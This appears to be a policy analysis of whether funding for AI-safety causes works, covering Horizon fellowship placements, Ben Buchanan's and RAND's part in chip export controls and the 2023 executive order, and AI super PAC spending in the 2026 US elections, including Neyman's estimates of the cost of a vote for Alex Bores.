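Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow while his office and Senator Elizabeth Warren's were writing letters about the China business of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. In August 2025, Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act. The bill would have required chip makers to get a licence to export their most powerful chips to China and certain other countries, and would have given American buyers 15 days to claim the chips first (MeriTalk, *Senators Push GAIN AI Act to Prioritize US Access to AI Chips*).

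Banks's office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Congressional offices often decline to discuss who wrote what, so the silence is not evidence either way. The evidence shows only that the fellow worked in the office. Several others could have supplied the idea or the wording. Warren's office was a partner in the effort, and Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) lists Microsoft and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation among the bill's supporters.

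The GAIN AI Act did well at first. Its supporters attached it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has come through that annual bill, according to Kraus's *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (2026). In October 2025, the Senate passed its version of the defence bill, including the GAIN AI Act, by 77 votes to 20 (Washington Technology, *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, 2025).

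But the House had passed a version of the defence bill without the GAIN AI Act, and the White House opposed the act. Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* reports that David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and crypto, urged Republican senators to drop it as early as September. Nvidia also lobbied heavily, and Banks later claimed the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill. In December, negotiators left the act out of the final defence bill.

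Part of the idea behind the GAIN AI Act may have survived in a regulation. In January 2026 the Commerce Department allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under conditions that included limits tied to sales to American customers, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) says the rule incorporated the act's core principles. The limits give this claim some support, but the rule also allowed chip sales to China that Warren opposes.

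Banks then took up the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would keep Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips out of China for at least 18 months. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include it and two related measures in the next defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

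The public evidence doesn't show whether the fellow wrote the section of the GAIN AI Act that gave American buyers priority or spent the year on something else. If the fellow did write it, the year's work may have influenced a federal regulation even though the bill failed; otherwise, the placement had no effect on the bill.

### Specialists in the executive branch

Another Horizon fellow, a data scientist, worked at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, where he studied how export controls might reduce dangers from the combination of AI and biology. The bureau was the agency best able to use his research, but the Washington Examiner does not link the research to any rule. He also received an offer to stay in government.

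Ben Buchanan led research on AI and cybersecurity at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown think tank where Horizon's co-founder also worked. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, joined the White House in March 2021. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) uses government records to show that Matheny then brought Buchanan in on an Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) assignment. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university every month.

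In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan traces the controls on advanced chips to a small group that arrived at the White House in 2021. The administration introduced the controls in October 2022, and the news site Semafor later called Buchanan one of their key architects. The group justified the controls first by pointing out that China could use the chips for nuclear weapons and code-breaking, and then by considering very powerful AI systems. Officials who doubted that AI itself would become dangerous could therefore support the policy too.

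It is harder to tell what would have happened without Buchanan. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, already wanted as large a technological lead as possible, so the White House might have restricted chips anyway, perhaps later or with different limits. But Buchanan was there when the policy began and had the rank to promote it. He was a director on the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy, and then special adviser for AI from June 2023, coordinating the administration's AI actions, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Ben Buchanan*. Dean Ball, an AI specialist in President Trump's science office, was in a weaker position. He told Statecraft that the science office had no formal power or budget and tended to be the Security Council's "little brother".

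Biden's largest AI policy was *Executive Order 14110*, which he signed on 30 October 2023. It gave agencies more than a hundred instructions and required developers of the most capable models to tell the government about their training plans and safety tests. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a large think tank that Matheny now runs, appear to have helped write it from outside the government.

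Senator Ted Cruz set out the evidence for this in a letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. He cited a Politico report that RAND researchers gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section on safety testing and reporting. He also pointed out that the order included all six recommendations that RAND scientist Jeff Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023.

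The six matches are weaker evidence than they seem. Such a long order was probably well advanced by the time of the hearing, less than six weeks before Biden signed it. Alstott, who had worked in the Biden White House with Matheny, may have recommended measures that he knew the administration already favoured. The written drafts are better evidence, though a White House lawyer could have rewritten them or used them only to confirm an existing plan.

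RAND describes a smaller role. A spokesperson said RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions, and RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, which can be true even if his staff drafted parts of it. Matheny told colleagues in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and an important executive action due the following week. RAND's researchers therefore worked on the order and probably changed some of its wording, but nobody has shown that Biden would have left out the reporting requirement without them.

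| Specialist | Where | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon fellow | Senator Blumenthal's office | Present in the office |
| Horizon fellow | Senator Banks's office | Present in the office |
| Horizon fellow | Senate Commerce Committee | Worked on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act |
| Horizon fellow | House Foreign Affairs Committee | Worked on export controls |
| Horizon fellow | Bureau of Industry and Security | Worked on export controls, as a researcher |
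| Ben Buchanan | White House | Helped to change chip policy |
| RAND researchers | Outside government | Worked on the 2023 order and probably changed its wording |

The two strongest cases are weak evidence about a typical fellowship. Buchanan was an established scholar when he joined the White House, he knew the official who hired him, and he served for all four years of Biden's term. The RAND researchers didn't need government posts. In the spring of 2023, according to Bordelon, Alstott also sent about 40 congressional staff a proposal for licensing advanced AI. An outside expert can therefore reach many offices at once, while a fellow usually serves one, but an outsider can't stay to defend a proposal during negotiations.

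### What lasted after January 2025

Specialists had helped write the 2023 order within months, but Trump quickly rescinded it after he returned to office, and companies no longer had to report to the government under it. A RAND paper from April 2024, quoted in Cruz's letter, had warned that a new president could overturn the order and asked Congress to consider more permanent legislation. Congress did not put the reporting requirement into law before Trump rescinded the order.

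Trump later adopted a weaker substitute. In June 2026 he ordered the Treasury and two security agencies to develop tests of advanced models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for these models (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, 2026). The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute had survived, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but Trump did not put it in charge. Daniel Remler of the think tank CNAS (2026) called it a mystery that the center was not at least a co-leader, given its experience.

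The chip controls lasted better. Trump's administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a late Biden measure that limited chip exports to countries around the world, and moved to rescind it. Restrictions on sales to China remained, although Trump relaxed them for two Nvidia chips, the H200 and the less powerful H20. His administration has also added some restrictions. Since November 2026, companies have needed a licence to ship certain chips to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026).

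Rivalry with China probably explains this better than the skill of the people who wrote the original controls. Many Republicans already wanted to keep advanced chips from China, while the 2023 order had become a partisan issue. A specialist's work in an agency or the White House is therefore more likely to last if the other party also has reasons to want the policy. The AI OVERWATCH Act would make the chip restrictions harder for a president to drop, but its ban on the most advanced chips might last only 18 months.

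A lasting policy may still be a bad one. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former member of Congress argues that export controls encouraged China to develop its own chips and cost American firms the sales that pay for research. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. These figures show that Chinese production is growing, but not how much of the growth the controls caused, since China also had its own strong reasons to become self-sufficient. AI-safety donors would need to settle this question before counting Buchanan's influence as a benefit.

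Buchanan left the White House in January 2025 and now teaches at Johns Hopkins University. Pirate Wires traced 35 former Biden staff who had worked on AI policy and found that most of those in senior positions had gone to universities and think tanks, with some in industry. These former staff keep their knowledge and could return under another president, but for now they have to persuade officials from outside. The Commerce Committee's fellow got a permanent job, and the two export-control fellows at least had offers. Posts on congressional committees and career posts in agencies may therefore keep expertise in government longer than White House posts, though a White House specialist can achieve more in the meantime.

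### Who should pay the people who write the rules

Critics object that donors with a stake in AI policy should not pay the people who help write it. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight told Politico that fellows should not work on any issue in which their funder has a specific policy interest. He described Horizon's programme as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called this a conflict of interest.

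Horizon is connected to the AI industry through Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which paid for Horizon's first class. He also invested in Anthropic in 2021. His stake had reportedly grown to about $500 million by 2025, when he transferred it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. In 2023, an Open Philanthropy official also sat on Anthropic's board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president.

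Some critics care more about the donors' beliefs than their investments. Coefficient Giving has close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many people in the movement worry that AI could cause human extinction. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Bordelon that this focus on extinction would draw lawmakers' attention away from bias, misinformation and other harms that AI already causes. She also expected a licensing system to protect the largest AI companies, because few others could comply with it.

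The Washington Examiner makes a similar complaint from the right about donors' influence on export controls. Senator Cruz went further, claiming that large technology companies were using IPA assignments to influence Biden's policy from the inside (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*). In July 2024 he wrote to four agencies to ask which AI staff they had brought in this way.

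Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, replied that the fellowship does not pursue particular policies or select people for their belief in long-term AI risks. Host offices decide what fellows work on, and Horizon does not send them to particular congressional offices. He and Open Philanthropy's spokesperson pointed out that other organisations, including TechCongress and AAAS, pay for technical fellows in Congress.

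Zwetsloot's account of who directs the work fits most of the cases. Heinrich's office and the House Science Committee both said their own staff supervised the fellows. Young's fellow was working on biotechnology and the Commerce Committee's mainly on an existing law, which would be odd assignments if Horizon were directing its fellows towards AI-safety bills. But the host offices have their own reasons to say they are in charge, and a member who directs a fellow's work can still depend heavily on the fellow's judgement of which options are workable.

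The evidence on selection is less favourable to Horizon. In August 2022, while still setting up the programme, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". In the same document, it welcomed ideological diversity and said that applicants did not need any particular worldview. Shared interests may therefore have helped an applicant without being a requirement, and Horizon later removed the wording about them. Some fellows have since published essays that criticise the more apocalyptic arguments about AI, so the programme has accepted people who disagree with its first funder. Horizon does not publish a survey of its fellows' views, so outsiders cannot tell whether such fellows are a small minority.

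Stretton's description of the fellows as industry staff fits the cases poorly. The concern is reasonable for Blumenthal's fellow, who had just left OpenAI, whose chief executive supported licensing. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had publicly opposed licensing that June because it looked like "picking winners". If Moskovitz had funded fellows to serve his investment in Anthropic, they would not be expected to help with a licensing plan. A financial interest is easier to see in the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American AI companies, including Anthropic, first claim on scarce chips. That would matter only if Banks's fellow worked on the bill.

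Buchanan's case also shows how easily critics can overstate donors' role. Taxpayers paid his White House salary, so neither Moskovitz nor Anthropic was paying him to write chip policy. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, which helped Buchanan build the expertise and contacts that got him the job. The Washington Examiner accepts that donors often choose people who already agree with them. Buchanan says he followed all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The donors' money gave someone with his views a better chance of working in the White House, which is a weaker kind of influence than directing his work there.

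Stretton's broader rule does not depend on a financial motive, so it would also cover Coefficient Giving's concern about catastrophic risks. It would stop most of Horizon's AI fellows from doing the work offices want them for. Applied evenly, it would also restrict many fellows whose sponsors care about climate, health or science policy. AI-safety groups are not unusual in funding staff who work on policy in which the funder has an interest. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) reports that a philanthropic venture of Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive with large AI investments, indirectly paid staff in Biden's science office.

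Better disclosure would address the objection with much smaller drawbacks. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who chaired the board of the House's independent ethics office, wants full disclosure of where fellows come from. He compares Horizon to a supposedly independent foundation that places foreign-policy experts in Congress with money from a pro-Israel lobby group. The Senate's existing forms require the name of whoever pays a fellow, so they could list Horizon but not its donors. The gap is larger at agencies, because they do not have to report IPA assignments to the government's personnel office.

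Host offices could also publish a list of the bills and letters each fellow worked on after the fellowship ends. That would answer the question about Banks's fellow and give donors much better evidence of what placements achieve. But offices may not want to give a bill's opponents something to attack. ArcaMax reports that in January 2026 Sacks shared a post alleging that former Obama and Biden staff were behind the AI OVERWATCH Act, although a Republican committee chair had introduced it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 soon afterwards.

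## Whether money elects candidates who favour AI-safety rules

Backing candidates works only if campaign money changes who wins, or at least how other politicians behave. Candidates who spend more tend to win, but this is poor evidence that money changes results, because donors prefer to give to candidates who already look likely to win. Political scientists have therefore run field experiments in which a campaign contacts some voters, chosen at random, but not others, and the researchers compare how the two groups vote.

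### How far campaigns persuade voters

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 experiments on campaign contact and advertising, nine of them their own. Their best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Campaigns could change minds months before election day, but the effect wore off before people voted. They also had some success when the opposing candidate held unusually unpopular positions and they worked unusually hard to find persuadable voters.

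Primaries are more promising than general elections. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns could persuade people in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, where party labels give little guidance.

Most of the experiments tested letters, phone calls and home visits. Few tested television, so the estimate of zero is less certain for the advertising that super PACs buy. The estimate also covers only persuasion, and a campaign can win votes by getting its existing supporters to turn out.

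Estimates of what a vote costs vary widely. In *Epistemic Spot Check*, Dickens (2025) did a quick literature search and found a study by Bombardini and Trebbi that put the cost at $145 per vote in elections between 1990 and 2000. In another study, Gerber sent randomised campaign mail and gained about one vote for every 12 households. If a household's mail costs a few dollars, a vote would cost a few tens of dollars, which Dickens thought was implausibly cheap. Neither figure comes from a race like a crowded Manhattan primary in 2026.

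### Neyman's estimate for Alex Bores

When Bores's campaign began in October 2025, Eric Neyman estimated what a donation to Bores would achieve. An extra vote matters only if Bores would otherwise narrowly lose, so Neyman needed to know how likely a narrow loss was and how much it would cost to reverse one.

Neyman started with a rough calculation, which assumed that the winner's lead over the runner-up was equally likely to be anything from zero to 30 percentage points. The chance of a lead below one point is then 1 in 30. With three serious candidates, Bores has a two-thirds chance of being one of the top two, and in a race that close he has a one-half chance of being behind. Multiplying 1/30 by 2/3 and by 1/2 gives a chance of 1 in 90, or about 1.1 percent, that Bores loses by less than one point. A more careful model, which allowed for Micah Lasher being the favourite, gave 1.45 percent.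 Neyman expected 90,000 votes, so 1,000 votes would be slightly more than one point, and he put the chance of Bores losing by fewer than 1,000 at 1.6 percent.

He then estimated the cost of a vote. His usual figure for a primary was $100, which he took from experts' casual estimates and his own intuition. He tripled it for Bores because the race would attract a lot of money and television advertising in New York is expensive. The rest is arithmetic:

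| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 1,000 more votes | 1,000 × $300 | $300,000 |
| Cost of one percentage point in the chance of winning | $300,000 ÷ 1.6 | About $190,000 |
| With the bonus for giving on launch day | $190,000 ÷ 2.5 | About $75,000 |
| With the allowance for opposing money | $75,000 ÷ 0.9 | About $85,000 |

The launch-day bonus reflects the endorsements that a strong start attracts. Political operatives told Neyman that early money was worth two to four times as much as later money. He used the lower end of this range because operatives have a reason to hurry donors. For gifts made later in 2025, he used a bonus of two, which put the cost at about $105,000 per point.

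The 10 percent allowance covers the risk that strong funding for Bores would provoke the AI industry's super PAC. Neyman thought the super PAC would probably attack Bores anyway, so an extra donation would increase its spending only slightly. He expected the super PAC to spend roughly $2 million if it entered the race.

These are marginal costs. Each further dollar buys fewer votes than the last, so spending 100 times $85,000, or $8.5 million, would not guarantee a victory. Neyman thought there was a 50% chance that the true launch-day cost was between $40,000 and $170,000.

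Michael Dickens rebuilt the model with the same structure but replaced most of the single numbers with ranges. His middle estimates mostly matched Neyman's. In his version, one point had an even chance of costing between $36,000 and $380,000. The comparable figure from Neyman is $105,000, because Dickens used the smaller bonus for early money. The range is wide mainly because Dickens was so unsure about the cost of a vote. He also thought the 10 percent allowance was too low, though he had no evidence for a better number.

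Dickens's replication is useful for checking Neyman's reasoning but is only weak evidence that the answer is right. Dickens described the bonus for early money and the allowance for opposing money as "completely made up". He thought another five to ten hours of research on the cost of a vote would improve the estimate more than anything else.

Two months before the primary, Neyman's *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* lowered his estimate of the votes a $3,500 donation would win from 12 to about five, which raised the cost per vote from $300 to $700. The race had stayed close, which made a donation about 1.5 times as valuable, but there was so much money in it that each dollar had about 2.5 times less effect. The bonus for early donations had also expired. He estimated that $3,500 would now raise Bores's chance of winning by slightly more than 0.01 percentage points, so a full point would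 cost a little over $300,000, nearly four times the launch-day price. He gave Bores a 30 percent chance of winning, up from 20 percent in October.

### Carrick Flynn in Oregon

Carrick Flynn's 2022 run for Congress is the best-known earlier attempt by effective altruists to elect one of their own. Flynn had worked on AI governance, but he campaigned in Oregon's new 6th district mainly on preventing pandemics. He had never held elected office. A super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, spent more than $10 million supporting him in the Democratic primary.

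Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, won with about 37 percent of the vote. Flynn came second with about 18 percent, or roughly 13,000 votes, so the super PAC alone spent more than $750 for each vote he received. His last few votes probably cost much more each, since voters had been seeing his advertisements for weeks.

The money made Flynn, a newcomer, well known, and without it he might have finished much lower. But it also became a main subject of the campaign. House Majority PAC, a group close to the party's House leaders, added about $1 million for Flynn, and several of his rivals jointly condemned it for taking sides in a primary. Flynn's defeat suggests that a very large sum cannot make up for a candidate's lack of local support. It is weaker evidence about AI safety as an issue, because Flynn hardly campaigned on it.

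### Alex Bores in New York

Bores was a much stronger candidate than Flynn, with his own donors and a record as a legislator, but he lost the June 2026 primary to Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote. Bores came second, a few thousand votes behind.

Outside spending was nearly equal, with $19 million helping Bores and $18 million helping Lasher or attacking Bores. The $19 million figure comes from *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), which counts all the super PACs that favour AI-safety rules. Public First alone spent about $15 million on Bores's behalf. On the other side, Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, spent another $10 million supporting Lasher.

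The result fits Neyman's view that the race would be close, but by the end his estimate of $700 a vote must have been much too low for super PAC money. At that price, $19 million would have won about 27,000 votes, almost a third of the usual turnout in that primary. Much of the money probably won votes at a far higher price or only cancelled out spending on the other side. If Bores lost by 3,000 votes, for example, he would have needed another $2.1 million even at $700 a vote, and nobody can tell whether that would have been enough.

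Some of Bores's supporters think the attacks on him backfired. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI-safety laws, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Calvin said the backlash then took Bores "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". He also said that Leading the Future did not celebrate Bores's defeat, and took this as a sign that the group knew it had not caused it.

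The attacks brought Bores national coverage, but their effect on his vote is less clear. Leading the Future named him as its main target less than a month after he entered the race, when many voters had not heard of him, so he would probably have risen in the polls anyway. He then benefited from $19 million in friendly spending, part of which the attacks provoked, so they may have helped him more through donors than through voters. The attacks may also have lost him more votes than the publicity won him.

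Lasher, who won, also agreed with Bores on much of AI policy. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, according to Axios, supports a moratorium on building new data centres. The $19 million could therefore at most have replaced a general supporter of regulation with a committed specialist in AI safety. Backing a candidate in a district where the likely winner opposed AI-safety rules could have made a bigger difference to how the district's representative voted on AI bills, though that candidate might not have championed the issue.

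### What the networks spent in 2026

Public First backed 17 candidates for Congress in the November elections, and 10 won, according to a Bloomberg count carried by NDTV Profit. Two of them, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, had written far-reaching state AI laws. Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, and two more races were still undecided.

Leading the Future lost one of these races when Scott Colom defeated Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith, a Mississippi Republican. Colom led by 4,669 votes out of more than 962,000 when AP called the race. Leading the Future's final total is 41 or 42 wins out of 48, depending on the other race. Its success rate is thus 85 to 88 percent, compared with 59 percent for Public First.

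Estimates of the money differ because they cover different things:

| Source | Favouring stronger rules | Favouring lighter rules | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | More than $63 million | At least $54 million | The two main networks |
| Politico, reported by ynet | $44.4 million | $27.9 million | All groups on each side |
| White | $79 million for both sides together | | House and Senate races |

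The first row includes Public First's own figure for its spending. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) gives a total for 68 seats, based on federal filings up to election day. The networks' totals are probably higher because they also include state races and issue advertising. Leading the Future, for instance, spent over $2 million to help Byron Donalds become governor of Florida.

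Politico's figures, which appear in ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), may leave out much of the general election. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. It then spent about $10 million on the general election, according to WIRED's reporting in Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Adding that $10 million to Politico's two figures gives about $82 million, close to White's total, so roughly $80 million is the best estimate of the money spent directly on congressional races.

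Daniel Eth had argued that Public First could match Leading the Future's influence with less money. The 2026 elections did not test his argument, because Public First spent more than Leading the Future according to both counts that separate the two sides' spending.

Both networks concentrated on primaries, in line with the experimental findings. An Intercept analysis reported by HR NEWS found that they had put $50.7 million into primaries by late October and only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general elections. Leading the Future thought money spent in primaries did more to make candidates known and shape their views on AI. The public's growing dislike of AI may also have discouraged both networks from spending more in the autumn.

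### Why win rates mislead

A political group can have a high win rate without changing the result of any race. If it backs 40 candidates who are certain to win and eight who each have an even chance, it should expect 44 wins out of 48, or 92 percent. A group that spent only on close races might win just half of them and still have elected several members of Congress who would otherwise have lost.

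The crypto industry's Fairshake network did much the same thing in 2026 and claimed a success rate of about 92 percent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of Fairshake's money went to candidates who lost.

Leading the Future also spread its money across many safe seats, including most of its $10 million for the general election, and some of its candidates had little record on AI. Donating to a candidate who will win anyway may still gain the donor access or goodwill, but the win isn't evidence that the money decided the race. The 41 wins also exclude Leading the Future's most expensive race, because it opposed Bores without backing anyone else.

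Public First's record looked much better before November. An article reposted by the Office of Ted Lieu reported that all of Public First's first 11 candidates except Bores had won their primaries. Leading the Future had won 25 of 26. (Brad Carson, Public First's co-founder, expected it to spend in 50 to 60 races by November, but it ended up with far fewer candidates for Congress.) These results are not clear evidence of influence either. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who usually win.

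In November, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and the national swing towards them outweighed any effect of the AI money. The president's party usually loses seats in a midterm election, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. Most Republicans backed by either AI network in the closest races lost, so a group's win rate depended heavily on how many Republicans it had backed.

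The results of the contested races in the next table provide little evidence on their own about whether money elects candidates who favour AI-safety rules. The spending figures come mainly from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, and the Stan and UA.News articles.

| Race | AI-related spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 8th district | About $600,000 from Public First against Republican Gabe Evans | Evans lost to Rutinel |
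| Alabama's 2nd district | $960,000 from Public First for Republican Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques won the primary but lost in November |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 from Public First for Republican Pete Ricketts in his primary | Ricketts won both |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million to $4.8 million from groups linked to Leading the Future for Republican Darline Graham | Graham lost |
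| North Carolina's 1st district | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Republican Laurie Buckhout in her primary | Buckhout lost in November |
| Montana's 1st district | About $590,000 from Leading the Future for Republican Aaron Flint | Flint lost |

Rutinel's victory helps people who want AI-safety rules, but Public First can claim only part of the credit. He was a Democrat challenging a Republican in a very good year for Democrats. You Can Push Back, a super PAC focused mainly on AI regulation and funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, also spent $977,000 supporting him in the primary. The general-election experiments give little reason to think that $600,000 in advertisements against Evans decided the race.

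Graham's defeat is also only weak evidence that AI money doesn't influence elections. Donald Trump won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024, but Republicans lost many seats in 2026 that they had expected to keep. The industry's support may have hurt Graham, whose opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline", but she might have lost by more without it.

Money more plausibly decided Valerie Foushee's primary in North Carolina. Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, narrowly held off a progressive challenger in March. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that a Public First super PAC had spent more than $1.6 million to help her. Advertising should have the best chance of changing the result when a large sum is spent on a close primary. But Foushee already held the seat, which was a major advantage, and nobody knows how she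 would have done without the money.

Public First could learn more by running its own experiments in the next elections. Before a primary, it could send leaflets to only half of a district's neighbourhoods, chosen at random, and compare the official results in the two halves. This would measure how much it costs to win a vote with leaflets, which Neyman and Dickens had to guess, in the kind of race these donors care about. It would not measure the effect of television advertising or of early money on endorsements.

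### Whether the money provokes a backlash

A large donation can also harm the cause it is meant to help. Voters may resent wealthy outsiders, opponents may raise more money in response, and politicians may associate AI safety with a few rich donors. All three happened to some extent in 2026, though they hurt the AI industry and its crypto allies most.

Fortune (2026) reported that in the Illinois primaries in March, AI and crypto groups mostly ran advertisements about opposing Trump and supporting liberal policies, and only occasionally mentioned their own industries. Their involvement still drew criticism. Fairshake spent more than $10 million against Juliana Stratton, who won the Democratic Senate primary by almost eight points. White thought at the time that it was unclear whether voters were punishing the donors or simply preferred strong candidates.

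The resentment was easier to see by the autumn. According to ynet, no Democratic election advertisement mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in the 2026 elections. Another 387 attacked large technology companies, at a total cost of more than $103 million. That was more than the AI super PACs spent on all House and Senate races combined. Much of the anger was about electricity bills, jobs and the data centres themselves, and would have existed without any super PAC, but the donations gave candidates someone convenient to blame.

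Leading the Future also lost some donors over its attacks on Bores. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed out of giving it another $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected, and the investor Ron Conway said he would not donate again. Carson called Bores's loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory" for AI-safety groups, according to an article republished by Encode AI. He claimed that pressure from his network had pushed OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. Carson had an incentive to present an expensive defeat as a success, but Brockman's and Conway's decisions support part of his account.

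People who favour large donations reply that the backlash is against the industry, not AI-safety rules. In the NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would fear angering voters more than they feared the industry's spending. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, made a point of criticising AI super PACs and won his June race for the state senate. Candidates who want AI-safety rules can therefore cite the industry's spending as a reason to vote for them.

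It is harder for that candidate to do so while accepting millions from the other AI network. Public First's best-known donor is itself a large AI company. In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressives, wants the new Democratic majority to protect Americans from "AI billionaires", a phrase that could easily include some of Public First's donors.

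Lasher's case also shows the limits of this objection, because he rejected the donors but promised to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores. The spending may therefore discredit the donors more than the rules they want. If so, it would do the most harm later, when AI-safety groups try to advise a member's office or when a fellow arrives from a programme with some of the same funders.

The crypto industry angered a Democratic ally by spending against another Democrat. Senator Ruben Gallego had supported crypto legislation and received about $10 million in help from a Fairshake affiliate in 2024. In 2026, Fairshake spent heavily against Sherrod Brown and lost. IBTimes UK's *'They're F**ked'* reports that Gallego then accused the industry of hypocrisy and said it had badly damaged its position. Brown is now returning to the Senate, and Elizabeth Warren, one of the industry's toughest critics,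 is expected to lead the Banking Committee. Public First runs a similar risk whenever it spends against a sitting member or helps a challenger in a seat the other party holds. In Alabama, it backed Marques in the Republican primary, and he went on to run against Shomari Figures, a Democrat who kept his seat.

Most voters probably never notice who paid for an advertisement. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, found before the June primary that AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance, although its importance had grown fastest. Large donations are therefore more likely to cause a backlash in a famous race like Bores's, where journalists report on donations, than in an obscure one. To avoid this, donors could support candidates with strong local backing, spend less per race and name their funders early. But they would then lose some of the publicity that deters other politicians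 from opposing AI-safety rules.

Neyman models backlash only as extra spending by the other side. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, four times what Neyman had expected if it entered the race. It would have spent much of this regardless of what any one donor gave. If opposing money and lost goodwill cancelled half of a donation's benefit instead of a tenth, the launch-day cost of one percentage point would be about $150,000 rather than $85,000. This change is smaller than the uncertainty over the cost of a vote, but it would apply to every race in which donors attracted the same attention.

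## What a sympathetic member can do after winning

Scott Wiener, Manny Rutinel and the other newcomers who won in November 2026 take office in January 2027. They have no federal record yet, so any estimate of how much they can do for AI-safety policy has to rest on the powers of a new House member and on what they achieved in their states.

### The powers of a new House member

Any member may introduce any number of bills, but committee chairs and party leaders decide which ones advance. A majority of the House can force a vote by signing a petition, though this rarely succeeds. Members have introduced hundreds of AI bills and few have passed, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Are Riding the AI Wave to Stardom*. A first-term champion's own bill therefore serves mainly to prepare an idea and gather supporters until conditions improve. Bores, for example, planned to turn the original RAISE Act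 into a national law that would require incident reports and independent safety tests. Wiener or Rutinel could introduce the same bill in January.

Amendments are more promising. When a committee works through a bill, each of its members can propose amendments, and changing a few words can change which companies a rule covers. On the House floor, the majority's leaders largely control which amendments members may offer, so a new member's influence depends heavily on which committees they join. In *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, Eric Neyman noted that members who raise more money tend to get better committee seats, and he hoped Bores would join the Science, Space, and Technology Committee.

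Committee members can also question company executives and agency heads at hearings, usually for five minutes each. This puts answers on the record, but if a company refuses to hand over documents, a new member normally needs the chair to issue a subpoena. Wiener and Rutinel will belong to the majority party, so members of their own party will chair the committees.

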